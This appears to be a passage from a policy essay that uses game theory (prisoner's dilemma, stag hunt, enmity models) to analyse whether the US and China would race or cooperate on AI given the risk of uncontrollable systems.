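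Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI in global competition. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, talks without penalties will change little. If they are in a stag hunt, shared tests and prompt warnings could help, because each side mainly needs evidence about what the other is doing.

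### Is an uncontrollable system worth having?

Advocates of assurance can reply that nobody gains by winning a race to build a system they can't control, because the winner would be harmed along with everyone else. If this is right, a country that assures its systems first gives up nothing worth having, and every other country has a selfish reason to do the same.

The reply assumes that the danger is large and that both sides believe it. In the stag hunt above, a developer will cheat on a safe rival unless it thinks the risk is above 25%. That threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, and falls to about 7% if a catastrophe scores −10 instead of 0. Most of the estimates that Russell attributes to AI executives, which range from 10% to 50%, are well above 7%.

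But both sides need to be worried. Suppose a catastrophe again scores 0, and A puts the risk at 30% while B puts it at 5%. B expects to score 3.8 by cheating while A sticks to assured designs, and only 3 by sticking to them too, so B will race. If A realises this, A will race too. Trump has called fears of AI overblown, so his government probably thinks more like B.

Advocates also assume that a developer who races will lose control. But a developer may expect to solve the control problem just in time, or to notice the danger and stop. Many useful systems also fall short of the dangerous level, so a government may agree that uncontrollable superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone and still want a better hacking model than its rival's. Each more capable system brings a real advantage until one can't be controlled, and nobody knows which one that will be.

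Finally, both sides must believe that a catastrophe would be worse than losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 think the two outcomes are equally bad, and they take large risks even though a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. A government that thought a rival's victory was as bad as a catastrophe could accept everything Russell says about the danger and still refuse to slow down alone.
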